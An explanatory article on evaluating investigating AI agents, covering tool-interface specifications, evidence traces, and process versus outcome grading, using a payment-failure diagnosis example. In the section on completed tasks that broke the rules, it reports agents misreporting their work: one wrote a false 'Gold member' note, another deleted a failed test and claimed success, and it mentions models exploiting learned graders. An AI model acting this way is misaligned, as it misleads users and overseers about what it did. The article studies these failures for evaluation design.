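# Evaluating AI agents that investigate: specifying the tool interface and checking the evidence behind the answer

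## What an agentic evaluation consists of

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input and grades its output by a set rule. With early language models, the input was usually a question, and the grader compared the reply with an answer key. In an agentic evaluation, the model gets a problem and a set of tools, and it has to find the facts it needs before it answers. Researchers build such tests for software repair, web research, customer service and fault diagnosis in computer systems.

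An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and reading what they return before it answers. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software called the *harness* picks up the request, runs the tool and passes the result back. The harness also supplies the instructions, manages how much of the earlier work the model can still see, and ends the run. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a backbone model plus its harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, takes the same view and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

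### One run, step by step

In a simplified example, a shop for train tickets runs as a set of small programs, or services, that call one another over a network. Users report that payments fail. The payment service is healthy, but it depends on the order service, whose database is in read-only mode, so every attempt to write to it fails. The example is based on a case in *Cloud-OpsBench*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), involving TrainTicket, a booking system of 41 services that researchers use for experiments. *Cloud-OpsBench* gives the agent twelve tools and far more material to search. The tool names here are invented.

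The harness starts the run by sending the model the users' complaint, a description of each tool and the required answer format. A good run might then go as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_dependencies(service="payment")` | The payment service depends on the order service |
| 2 | `get_logs(service="order")` | Repeated errors: `order-db` rejected a write |
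| 3 | `get_database_settings(database="order-db")` | Read-only mode is on |
| 4 | Answers: `order-db` is at fault, because it is read-only | The harness ends the run |

Each choice depends on an earlier result. The agent learns of the order service in step 1 and requests its log in step 2; the log contains the name of the database, which the agent needs for step 3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool call as an action whose consequence becomes part of the next observation. The harness records every call with its arguments, every result and the final answer in the *run record*. Anthropic calls this record a transcript and lists "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, but "trace" can be confusing because an evidence trace is a different object.

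The same incident could serve as a static question. The tester would give the model a file of logs and measurements that includes the rejected writes, and ask what went wrong. This tests whether the model can find and interpret evidence that someone else has collected. As Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't test whether a model that starts with only a complaint about payments would look up the payment service's dependencies, pick out the order service from the results, and request its logs.

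A little notation makes the difference exact. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, write a run as a series of actions and observations, so that before step *t* the agent has in hand

$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where *x* is the task, each *a* a tool call and each *o* the result. In a static test *x* already contains every observation that matters. In an agentic test *x* is a sentence about failed payments, and which observations the model ever sees depends on the calls it makes. Two models that read logs equally well can therefore finish with quite different evidence. The border is less sharp than this suggests, since a model that searches a large archive with code is also choosing what to look at, but an archive gives it no practice in deciding which part of a running system to question next.

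### What the agent did and what it had to observe

The run record is a history of one attempt. To judge the attempt, a grader also needs a statement of what a sound investigation of this incident has to observe, and that statement belongs to the task. It can exist before any agent has tried it. For the payment failure it has three *evidence items*:

- **E1:** the payment service depends on the order service.
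- **E2:** the order service's log shows rejected writes.
- **E3:** the order service's database is set to read-only.

The items and the support relations among them make up the *evidence trace*. E1 ties the users' complaint to the order service; without it, trouble in the order service might be a coincidence. E2 locates a failure there that would block a payment. But databases reject writes for several reasons, such as a full disk or a withdrawn permission, so it takes E3 to settle the diagnosis.

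Each run receives an *outcome score*, which compares the final answer with the correct one, and a *process score*, which compares the run record with the evidence trace. The agent in the table does well on both. Another agent might go straight to the order service's log, see the rejected writes and answer that the database is read-only. It would get the same outcome score, but it would have observed only one of the three items, and it would have given the same answer if the disk had been full. Its run never reached *evidence closure*, the point at which the observed items are enough to justify the answer. A correct answer from such a run is an *ungrounded success*. An agent can also collect all three items and still wrongly blame the payment service.

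The outcome of a diagnosis is the agent's answer. If the agent's job is to change something, the grader has to check whether the change was made, not just what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Step-by-step marking before agents

Researchers began grading language models' steps as well as their answers on school mathematics problems. *Intermediate supervision* is the general term for labeling the steps before the final answer, whether to score a model or to train it.

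In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome-based training, they had the model write many solutions to each problem and trained it on those that ended in the right number, regardless of whether the steps were correct. For process-based training, they had the model imitate full solutions written by people. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often human annotators found at least one wrong step behind a correct final answer.

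The two methods had similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% after outcome-based training and 22.3% after process-based training. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers relied on a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. One of the outcome-trained model's solutions states that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the correct 12 face masks. The gap in step errors is a rough estimate, since annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when both annotators had to object, and 31.7% and 18.0% when one objection was enough.

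The best system in the study reduced final-answer error to 12.7% and step error to 3.4%. It was first trained on human solutions, then trained further with a grading model that had learned only from whether final answers were right. That grading model still agreed with the human labels for steps 85% of the time, more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and that in arithmetic a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. They warned against expecting the same result in other fields.

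About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, reported a clearer result on the much harder MATH dataset. The researchers trained only the graders, which were built on GPT-4, and left the solver unchanged. For each of 500 test problems, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions, a grader picked the one it rated highest, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer. The outcome-supervised grader was trained on final answers. The process-supervised grader was trained on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps across 75,000 solutions, and it scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

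Choosing solutions with the process-supervised grader solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised grader and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The comparison was not quite fair, because the graders were trained on different sets of solutions, and the outcome grader's set was about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical data, using their large grader in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data they tried. They noted that, compared with the DeepMind study, they had used a more capable model, far more human feedback and harder problems.

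Both studies were about training, and the models are old. Their finding that a right answer and sound steps are separate quantities also applies to evaluation, where a tester who measures only one can be badly wrong about the other.

### When the steps are tool calls

Uesato and colleagues noted in passing that their distinction applies to any sequence of actions, but moving from algebra to tools is harder than this remark suggests. A reader can check a line of mathematics against the lines above it, but can't confirm whether the order service's log contains rejected writes just by checking the agent's logic. *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that look up documents as they reason, makes the general point that each step needs two checks, one for valid reasoning and one for grounding in what the model retrieved.

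The next difficulty is exploration, because a step can be sensible even if it finds nothing. An engineer who checks the payment service's own log first and finds nothing has acted sensibly, whereas a line of algebra that leads nowhere is usually a poor one. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs, using a neutral label for reasonable steps that don't advance the task, such as following a valid web address to a missing page. They also stress that some tool calls, such as deleting a file, have effects no later step can undo, whereas a mathematician can cross out a line and go back.

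Their labels show that the correctness of an agent's steps is only loosely related to the outcome. Even in successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were wrong, depending on the source of the tasks. The weakest of the five models had a surprisingly high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early and so had fewer chances to go wrong. This is a problem for any score that divides by the number of steps the agent took. An evidence trace avoids it because the list of items is fixed, so an agent that quits after step 1 has observed only E1.

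Graders built for one kind of step also do not carry over well to others. Li and colleagues gave graders pairs of possible tool calls, one right and one plausibly wrong. Many of the general-purpose graders, including those trained on mathematics or web browsing, struggled to beat 55% on average, where guessing would give about 50%. It is also unclear what a label for a single tool call should mean. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a common workaround, estimating the value of an action from how the run eventually turned out, but this makes the label depend on the outcome again. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to score well with a learned grader can end up exploiting the grader's mistakes. Checking an evidence item is simpler than judging a step. The check for E3 is whether the text a tool returned showed the read-only setting, and a few lines of code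 can often decide that.

### Why the interface and the trace need each other

An evaluation of investigation requires a defined *tool interface* and an evidence trace. The interface definition must state in full which tools exist, what they accept and return, how they fail and what limits apply, because evaluators otherwise can't tell which evidence was obtainable. They need the trace to check whether the agent obtained that evidence.

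Suppose the trace for the payment failure lists E3, but none of the tools can read a database's settings. An agent that observes E1 and E2 and answers that the database is probably read-only has gone as far as the tools allow, so its score of two items out of three reflects the limits of the tools. Even when the right tools exist, an item may be unreachable. The log tool might return only the latest fifty lines, which no longer include the rejected writes, or the settings tool might require a database name that appears nowhere else. If the interface is written down, the tester can check before any agent runs that some series of permitted calls reaches every item. Wang and colleagues keep a case only if it passes such a check. Similar failures occur in well-known tests. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which showed that an agent can fail through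 no fault of its own when a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the grading code looks in one particular place.

Suppose the tool interface is flawless, but there is no trace specifying what evidence the task requires. The run record contains nine calls and a confident, correct answer. One grader accepts the rejected writes as sufficient proof, while another wants to see the setting itself. The run record can't settle their disagreement, which is about what the task required.

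Even with a trace, the grader needs to know the tool interface to understand what the trace shows. An empty reply from the log tool could mean that the order service logged no errors, or that the agent misspelled the service's name. Whether the agent has learned anything from the reply depends on how the tool reports a bad name. Li and colleagues attach descriptions of the available tools to every decision a grader judges.

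## Deciding whether the final answer is enough

An evidence trace takes work to write and check, and many testers grade only the final answer. Whether that is enough depends on how easily an agent could be right without investigating and on how people will use the score.

### Right answers without an investigation

The simplest route is a guess based on what is common. Suppose a benchmark has ten components and five types of fault, and asks for both the faulty component and the type of fault. There are 50 possible answers, so a blind guess is right 2% of the time. Two habits can raise that rate a lot. Say that the component in the alert is the faulty one in half the cases, and that one type of fault, a full disk, makes up 40% of them. An agent that always repeats the component in the alert and always blames a full disk will score

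$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20,$$

as long as the two are unrelated. That is ten times the blind rate, and the agent hasn't called a single tool.

If an agent truly solves a share *x* of the cases and guesses on the rest with success rate *g*, its score is

$$s = x + (1 - x)\,g.$$

With *g* at 20%, an agent that scores 60% has solved half the cases. One that scores 30% has solved only 12.5%, and more than half of its correct answers are guesses. This way of guessing also doesn't transfer to other systems. In a company where the alert names the right component one time in ten, and a tenth of the faults are full disks, an agent relying on the same two habits would score 1%.

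A rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates guessing as a moderate problem once it would pass about 10% of the time, whether the guess is blind or uses surface features of the task. The imaginary benchmark seems safe against blind guesses, but informed guesses would pass too often.

If the benchmark requires only the name of the faulty component, an agent can score 50% by repeating the alert. Existing benchmarks can be about as easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules matched or beat the leading diagnosis models on four widely used benchmarks. Repeating the alert doesn't work for the payment failure, because the fault isn't in the service that users complain about.

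Even when the alerts carry real evidence, a score can depend little on exploring. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave open models a list of alerts, along with tools for looking up components and their connections. In one of the two systems tested, a blind guess at location and fault type was right 2% of the time, as in the example above. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model used the exploration tools in only 23.4% of its runs across both systems. On the system with the 2% guess rate, it still got location and type right in 27% of cases, against 29% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The route it gave for the fault's spread existed in the system only 1% of the time. It also scored 27% with no tools, when the prompt contained the alerts and a map of the system. These models are weak by current standards, but the test design would mislead with strong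 ones too.

A model may also answer from what it learned in training. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 220 requests on live English and Korean websites, and listed what an agent had to see on the site to justify each answer. In one run on Coursera, which offers online courses, the agent recommended Google Data Analytics as suitable for beginners without leaving the landing page to open a program's page. The best agent, built on Google's Gemini, succeeded in 83.2% of tasks, but it succeeded, saw the required evidence and kept its main claims within that evidence in only 48.6%. In 12.7% of tasks it succeeded without seeing the required evidence, and in 21.8% it saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence supported. Three people reviewed 27 runs that a judge model had placed in the first group, and all three agreed with it on 25. The standard is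 strict, and Nam and colleagues concede that it can penalize an answer that combines evidence with common sense.

An agent can also come across the answer itself while searching. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) reports scores 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the correct answer was placed within an agent's reach than when a matching wrong answer was placed there.

The hardest route to spot is a causal story that the agent writes after choosing its answer. For the payment failure, it might write, "The order database went into read-only mode, so the order service could not save orders and payments failed." All of this is true, but the agent may not have observed any of it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) describes a sales dashboard that shows $124 million instead of the expected $127 million, with no error message. The cause is a table several steps upstream that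 supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table, but one has inspected the rates and the payments and followed the connections between them, while the other has read only the dashboard figure and a build log. Across seven proprietary models, an average of 48% of answers were correct, and in an average of 18% of those correct answers, the agent had opened less than half of the reference evidence.

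Committing to an answer early usually makes an agent less accurate. In the runs that Riddell and colleagues examined, agents that settled on one explanation too soon were right at least 15 percentage points less often than the others. But an outcome score doesn't reveal this problem when the agent's first idea happens to be correct.

### What 5,000 diagnoses contained

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' answers with their accounts of how a fault had spread. They took 500 faults from RCABench, a benchmark built on TrainTicket, the same booking system as in the payment failure. For each fault they drew a reference map of the affected services, with an arrow wherever one service had passed the fault to another, and two reviewers checked every map. They ran nine harnesses with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and one of them again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the end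 of each of the 5,000 runs, the agent named the faulty service and gave its own map.

Two scores compare the agent's map with the reference. Node F1 covers the services and Edge F1 covers the arrows. If *E* is the agent's set of arrows and *E*\* the reference set, then

$$\text{Edge F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|},$$

which falls both for missing arrows and for wrong ones. In the payment failure the trouble went from the database to the order service and from there to the payment service. An agent that lists all three, but draws both arrows from the database, gets a Node F1 of 1 and an Edge F1 of 0.5.

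| Harness and model | Named the right service | Node F1 in correct runs | Edge F1 in correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

No combination scored above 0.67 on arrows, even counting only runs with the right answer. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised the share of right answers by 10.8 points but left the maps in its correct runs almost unchanged. Lu and colleagues note a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, where 76.0% of agents identified a correct service but 61.5% followed a verified path.

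These scores measure the agent's account, not the evidence it saw. The agents didn't have to back each arrow with a query, so a model could add one from general knowledge of TrainTicket, which is public. It could also leave out a connection it had observed. The reference map covers everything the fault touched, but a sound diagnosis needs only one supported route from symptom to cause. An Edge F1 of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the correct diagnoses lacked support.

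The run records are more direct evidence. Four of the harnesses let the agent query the same store of logs and measurements, so their steps were comparable. Agents in correct runs more often went back to services on the fault's path and acted on the results of their last query. In failing runs, they drifted to unrelated services or got empty results. Failing runs were also longer, so a long run record is not a sign of a thorough investigation. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen averaged 50.7 rounds of tool calls when it was wrong and 43.1 when it was right.

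Lu and colleagues then coded 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs and found three families of failure, often several in one run. Sometimes the agent never gathered the decisive evidence. In 68.3% of Qwen's failures, for instance, it asserted, without testing the connection, that a fault had spread from one service to another. Sometimes it gathered the evidence but misread it, as when it took a silent service for a healthy one (44.2%). Sometimes it disregarded the evidence, keeping its first hypothesis after contrary results (34.6%). On a second benchmark, failed runs averaged 3.29 types of failure and correct runs averaged 0.71, so runs that reached the right answer often had flaws too.

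To test whether these patterns were useful, the researchers built DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that they added to existing agents. It shows the agent what data exist before its first query, gives it a checklist, and makes it reconcile its draft answer with the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of harness, model and benchmark tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both came from a benchmark of only 57 cases. The smallest amounted to two more correct answers, and the largest started from a baseline of two correct answers. A test on 400 other incidents, repeated five times, provides stronger evidence, with accuracy rising from 43.5% to 52.5%. The agent used about 80% more tokens with DiagGuard, but a version with only the checklist and final check used even more and gained less than half as much, so extra computation alone doesn't explain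 the result. Even a team that cares only about right answers can therefore benefit from studying run records, because the designers could not have learned what to fix from an outcome score.

### Completed tasks that broke the rules

An agent that acts for a customer can leave the records in the right state and still mishandle the case. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied this by running GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. A judge model checked each run on six points, including whether the agent followed company policy, reported data correctly and did what it said it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed on at least one point.

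In one run, a passenger with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The run got full marks because the agent had used the lookup tool and left the database unchanged. A check on what the agent had observed would also have passed the run, so finding the error requires comparing the note with the profile.

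Such failures can change which model looks best. In the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on ordinary success, but lost by 16% to 27% once Cao and colleagues excluded runs with violations. The ranking also reversed on the 70 English requests in Nam and colleagues' web tasks, where an agent built on Claude had higher task success than one built on GPT (80.0% to 70.0%) but lower grounded success (35.7% to 51.4%).

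The range of 27% to 78% needs careful reading because it gives an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden refund. GPT-5 was the judge and also had the lowest violation rate as an agent. The researchers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged, but that check can't detect violations the judge missed.

Figures from real use are much lower, but they measure a narrower and more serious problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, used a judge model to look for overselling, meaning claims that made an agent's work seem more complete or more certain than it was. Severe overselling, which was either blatant or had serious consequences, appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions in the public SWE-chat dataset and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. These figures differ too much for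 either to serve as a general rate. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. A grader that ran only the remaining tests would not have detected the deletion.

### The case for grading only the result

Many builders still prefer to grade the end state and accept any route to it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* argues for this with the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room. ThinkingBox, a system for running such tests, compares the booking and the support ticket with the required final state instead of relying on the agent's claim that it added the request.

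The evaluation doesn't normally check the order of the tool calls. A test that required four particular calls in sequence would fail an agent that read the support ticket first, skipped a needless profile lookup or retried after a temporary error. Anthropic similarly advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee.

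This objection is strong against fixed sequences of steps but weaker against an evidence trace, which leaves the agent free to choose how to find the facts. An agent can learn that the order database is read-only by looking up the setting, or from an error message that gives read-only mode as the reason for a rejected write. Nam and colleagues wrote their requirements this way. For a question about a protection plan, the agent has to see the plan's name, price and terms, but it can find them on any page. When two people independently wrote requirements for 50 tasks, their lists matched on 48. The standard also did not simply reward longer searches. On the Korean tasks, the Gemini agent's grounded successes took 15.9 steps on average, compared with 18.9 for all its successes.

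The objection is still partly right, because the grader that Kwok and colleagues built checks for only one path of evidence per case. They acknowledge that it can give too little credit to an agent that proves the same cause another way. A tester who writes a trace has to look for other ways to prove the cause.

Checking for a fixed end state can also fail an agent that acted well. In another airline case from Cao and colleagues, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules did not allow her to cancel. The benchmark expected a refusal and an unchanged database. The agent refused, then offered her a new booking, which the policy permitted. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The agent passed only because of this, since a completed booking would have changed the database.

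Advocates of outcome grading make exceptions to it. Microsoft checks tool calls when a task requires or forbids a particular action, and uses a judge model to check that the agent told the traveler that the quiet room was not guaranteed. For research agents, Anthropic recommends checking that the sources support the claims and that the answer covers the key facts. It also advises testers to read run records regularly, since the grader may be at fault when a run fails.

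### When an outcome score is enough

The hotel request suits outcome grading because the booking record contains nearly everything the traveler wants. An agent is very unlikely to produce the right record by luck, and if the record is right, it doesn't matter to the traveler which page the agent read first. Microsoft's controls also make the result attributable to the agent. Every run starts from the same known records, the agent can change them only through the tools provided, and a simulated user supplies missing details only when asked.

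A diagnosis is different because it is often one choice from a short list, and nobody can confirm it by looking at it. Kwok and colleagues contrast it with code, which a compiler or tests can check. An engineer with failing payments doesn't have the answer key that a benchmark has, and must decide from the agent's evidence whether to change the database.

If the agent's task were to restore payments, a grader could make a test payment. It would also have to check for side effects, because an agent could get payments working by connecting the order service to an empty database and losing every existing order.

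An outcome score is enough when three conditions hold: the grader can check the whole result, including side effects and anything the agent had to tell the user; an informed guess would rarely pass; and nobody will treat the score as a measure of how well the agent investigated or need to know the agent's reasons. If any condition fails, the tester should also score the run against an evidence trace.

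| Task | Is an outcome score enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Add a preference to a hotel booking | Yes, with a check on what the agent told the guest | The records show the rest of the result |
| Fix a bug | Yes, if the tests cover the required behavior and the agent can't alter them | Running the code checks the result |
| Restore payments | Yes, if the grader also checks existing data and settings | A test payment alone would miss damage |
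| Explain why payments fail | No | A guess can be right, and an engineer needs grounds to act |
| Recommend a course from a live website | No | The model can answer from memory, and the site may have changed |

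## Specifying the tool interface

A tester has to write down what the tools do and which rules govern the run, so that readers of the score can check that the agent could have obtained every evidence item.

### A specification for the payment failure

Five read-only tools are enough for the simplified incident. `get_config` replaces the earlier `get_database_settings` and also covers services.

| Tool | What it returns | Order and limit |
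|---|---|---|
| `get_dependencies(service)` | The services and databases that this service calls directly | Alphabetical, complete |
| `get_logs(service, before, contains)` | Log lines with their times; the last two arguments are optional filters | Newest first, 100 lines per call, with a count of the older lines left out |
| `get_config(component)` | The current settings of one service or database, without comment | Alphabetical, complete |
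| `get_metrics(component, metric)` | One value per minute for `error_rate`, `request_rate` or `disk_used` | Oldest first, last 60 minutes |
| `get_status(component)` | `running` or `stopped`, meaning only whether the process is up | One value |

The other rules apply to all five tools.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Errors | A wrong name returns `unknown component`. A malformed call returns the name of the faulty argument. An empty list means that no lines matched. |
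| Permissions | The agent may read every component's data. It can't run other commands or open the benchmark's own files. |
| Side effects | No call changes the system or adds a line to a log. |
| Time and state | Everything stays as it was at 14:05, so the same call always returns the same result. |
| Budget | 20 calls, including calls that return an error. The final answer doesn't count. |
| Stopping rule | The run ends when the agent answers. After the 20th call it gets one last turn in which to do so. |
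| Versions | The report gives exact versions of the tools, the harness and the stored data. |

Three calls are enough to collect all the evidence, and the other 17 leave room for false starts.

### Names, arguments and errors

Before first calling a tool, an agent knows only its name and stated purpose. If the description of `get_config` mentioned only services, an agent might never try it on a database. A reader who hasn't seen the description can't tell whether the agent overlooked a tool or had no reason to think it would help.

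Argument types raise a similar problem. An agent might refer to the order service as `order`, `order-service` or `ts-order-service`, and a strict tool accepts only one. Unless the specification states which names the tool accepts, readers can't tell how many of the 20 calls failed only because the agent used the wrong name. Wang and colleagues reduce this waste by treating equivalent requests as the same.

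In a controlled study, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (March 2026) tested whether the way these rules are written makes a difference. They described the same tools to an agent in three ways: in ordinary prose; in JSON Schema, a machine-readable format that lists each argument with its type and permitted values; and in JSON Schema with detailed error messages that name the argument at fault. They generated the prose and the schema from one master description, so that neither contained rules the other lacked.

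The agent attempted eight software tasks involving logs, measurements, settings and code, with a budget of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. Three repetitions of every combination made 288 runs, of which 276 counted after timeouts were excluded. Malformed calls fell from an average of 5.39 per run with prose to 3.72 with either version of the schema, but well-formed calls that didn't help with the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Together, that makes 6.32 bad calls per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema, when the average budget was about seven steps. The agent wasted nearly all its calls in every condition and never solved a task.

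Part of the rise is automatic, since only a well-formed call could count as unhelpful. The detailed error messages made no difference to these averages. The model was a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can do the tasks. Testers can still use the distinction between malformed and unhelpful calls. A malformed call is partly due to the interface, so it should not count as a poor choice of what to investigate.

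Error messages also affect what an agent can reasonably conclude. The specification requires a separate error for a wrong name, so that an agent can't mistake a misspelled request for a clean log. With stored data, an empty result can also mean that nobody recorded the answer to that query. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a query outside the stored set gets an error or an empty result, depending on the tool. If a report doesn't explain such cases, a reader can't tell whether an agent that ruled out the order service saw a clean log or a failed lookup.

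### The meaning of results

Throughout the incident, `get_status` returns `running` for the order database because the process is up. An agent that takes this to mean "working normally" will rule out the faulty component. This is either a reasoning mistake or the result of a misleading label, depending on how the specification defined `running`.

Some tools in published benchmarks don't work as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) took 34 tools meant to change something, such as a booking or a record, from four benchmarks. They compared the tools with the descriptions given to agents and confirmed seven defects. They then checked every tool of this kind in AgentDojo, a security-focused benchmark, and found that at least 5 of 25 didn't match their descriptions. One calendar tool is described as canceling an event so that it no longer appears,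 but both tools that list events still return it. An agent that checked its work would therefore find good evidence that the cancellation had failed.

Test environments always simplify, so a tester needs a way to decide which simplifications matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless only if the agent is told about it. Mentioning it in a code comment or in the published paper is not enough, because the agent reads neither.

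### Ordering and truncation

Many tools return only part of a long result. The specification has to state how much the tool returns, in what order, and whether the agent can get the rest. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the agent overlooked a fact or never received it.

Suppose `get_logs` had no filters and returned only the latest 100 lines. The order service has logged 139 routine lines since the last rejected write, so no call could return that write (E2). The agent could still learn that payments depend on the order service (E1), find the database through `get_dependencies`, and look up the read-only setting (E3). Without E2, though, even a flawless investigation would score two out of three and never reach evidence closure. If `get_dependencies` listed only services, the agent could learn the database's name only from the log. E3 would then be out of reach too, and the best possible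 score would be one out of three.

In both cases, a fault in the interface is counted as the agent's failure. If 30 of a benchmark's 100 incidents had this defect, no agent could reach closure in more than 70% of them, and the shortfall would look like carelessness. With the `before` argument, the agent can get lines 101 to 200 by making a second call.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found a defect of this kind in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from recordings of activity inside the Linux operating system. Its harness truncated tool results after a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs it truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window. The results always listed their contents in the same order, so the harness removed whatever came last. Among the truncated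 results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while the list next to it did so in 99.3%. In a recording from a production system, the harness removed all 128 records of the type that contained the evidence.

Accuracy split the same way. The agent got 40 to 55 of 60 cases right when the evidence was in the list that survived the cut, and 0 to 24 when it was in the other list. To find out whether the cut was responsible, Sehgal and colleagues put the cut back into a repaired version of the agent. The agent named the right program in all 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. The faulty program was the busiest in the recording, so its name also appeared elsewhere. On the production recording, where there was no independent second route to the answer, the repaired agent was right in 3 of 6 runs and the defective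 one in 0 of 5. These numbers are too small to explain the whole gap in accuracy. They do suggest that a truncation defect can go unnoticed while agents have calls to spare, and that agents on a tight budget could fail because of the extra calls.

A notice that text is missing from a tool result also helps. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 runs by coding agents. Only 0.9% of the tool results were cut, but they were spread over 367 of the runs. When the notice suggested a way to recover the missing text, such as a narrower search, the agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a notice without a suggestion. The comparison was observational and included only 50 notices without a suggestion, but a tester can add one with a single line of text.

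Long results cause trouble more often with some tools than with others. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark built on real applications, reports overlong tool results in roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, though the tasks that produce long results may be harder for other reasons.

A tester who saves only part of each tool result can't check later whether an output limit applied. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a comparison between output limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes that was inconclusive because the logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result. Nobody could tell whether either limit had ever applied.

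### Permissions and side effects

If an agent diagnoses the payment failure without checking the database's settings, it may not have thought to check them, or it may not have had access. Readers can tell which only if they have a list of the agent's permissions. The list should match what the software enforces. In tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the description of a tool for adding mobile data says that the phone line must be active, but someone had disabled the check. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the tool to add 40 GB to a suspended line, and it billed the customer $80.

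The researchers then built 1,120 runs that triggered this defect. The benchmark's grader passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them after the researchers repaired it. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, and how often agents do is unknown.

A tool's side effects matter even when the agent is only trying to observe the system. Suppose `get_status` tested a service by sending it a request, and each test added five lines to the service's log. After three status checks, a rejected write that had been 90 lines from the end of the log would be 105 lines from the end, and a tool that returns only the last 100 lines would no longer show it. The agent would have lost access to the evidence by checking carefully, and a reader who didn't know about the side effect couldn't tell that this had happened.

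The opposite defect is a tool that reports a change it never makes. In MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, the harness replies that each request to write a record was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's paper explains this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The grader relies on the same message, so the score for these tasks shows whether the agent sent a suitable request, not whether it would have noticed a failed write.

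### Time and state

"The latest 100 lines" of a log is ambiguous unless the specification includes the time at which the log stops updating. If the system keeps running, an agent that reads the order log immediately may see a line that is no longer among the latest 100 when a slower agent reads it. Readers who don't know whether the log was still updating can't tell whether two agents had the same evidence available.

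State includes less obvious things, such as the random numbers that a simulation uses. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were in the printed output. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and test verdicts, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to about four. A tester who grades the end state could perhaps ignore differences in printed output, but they matter in a test of investigation because the printed output is the evidence.

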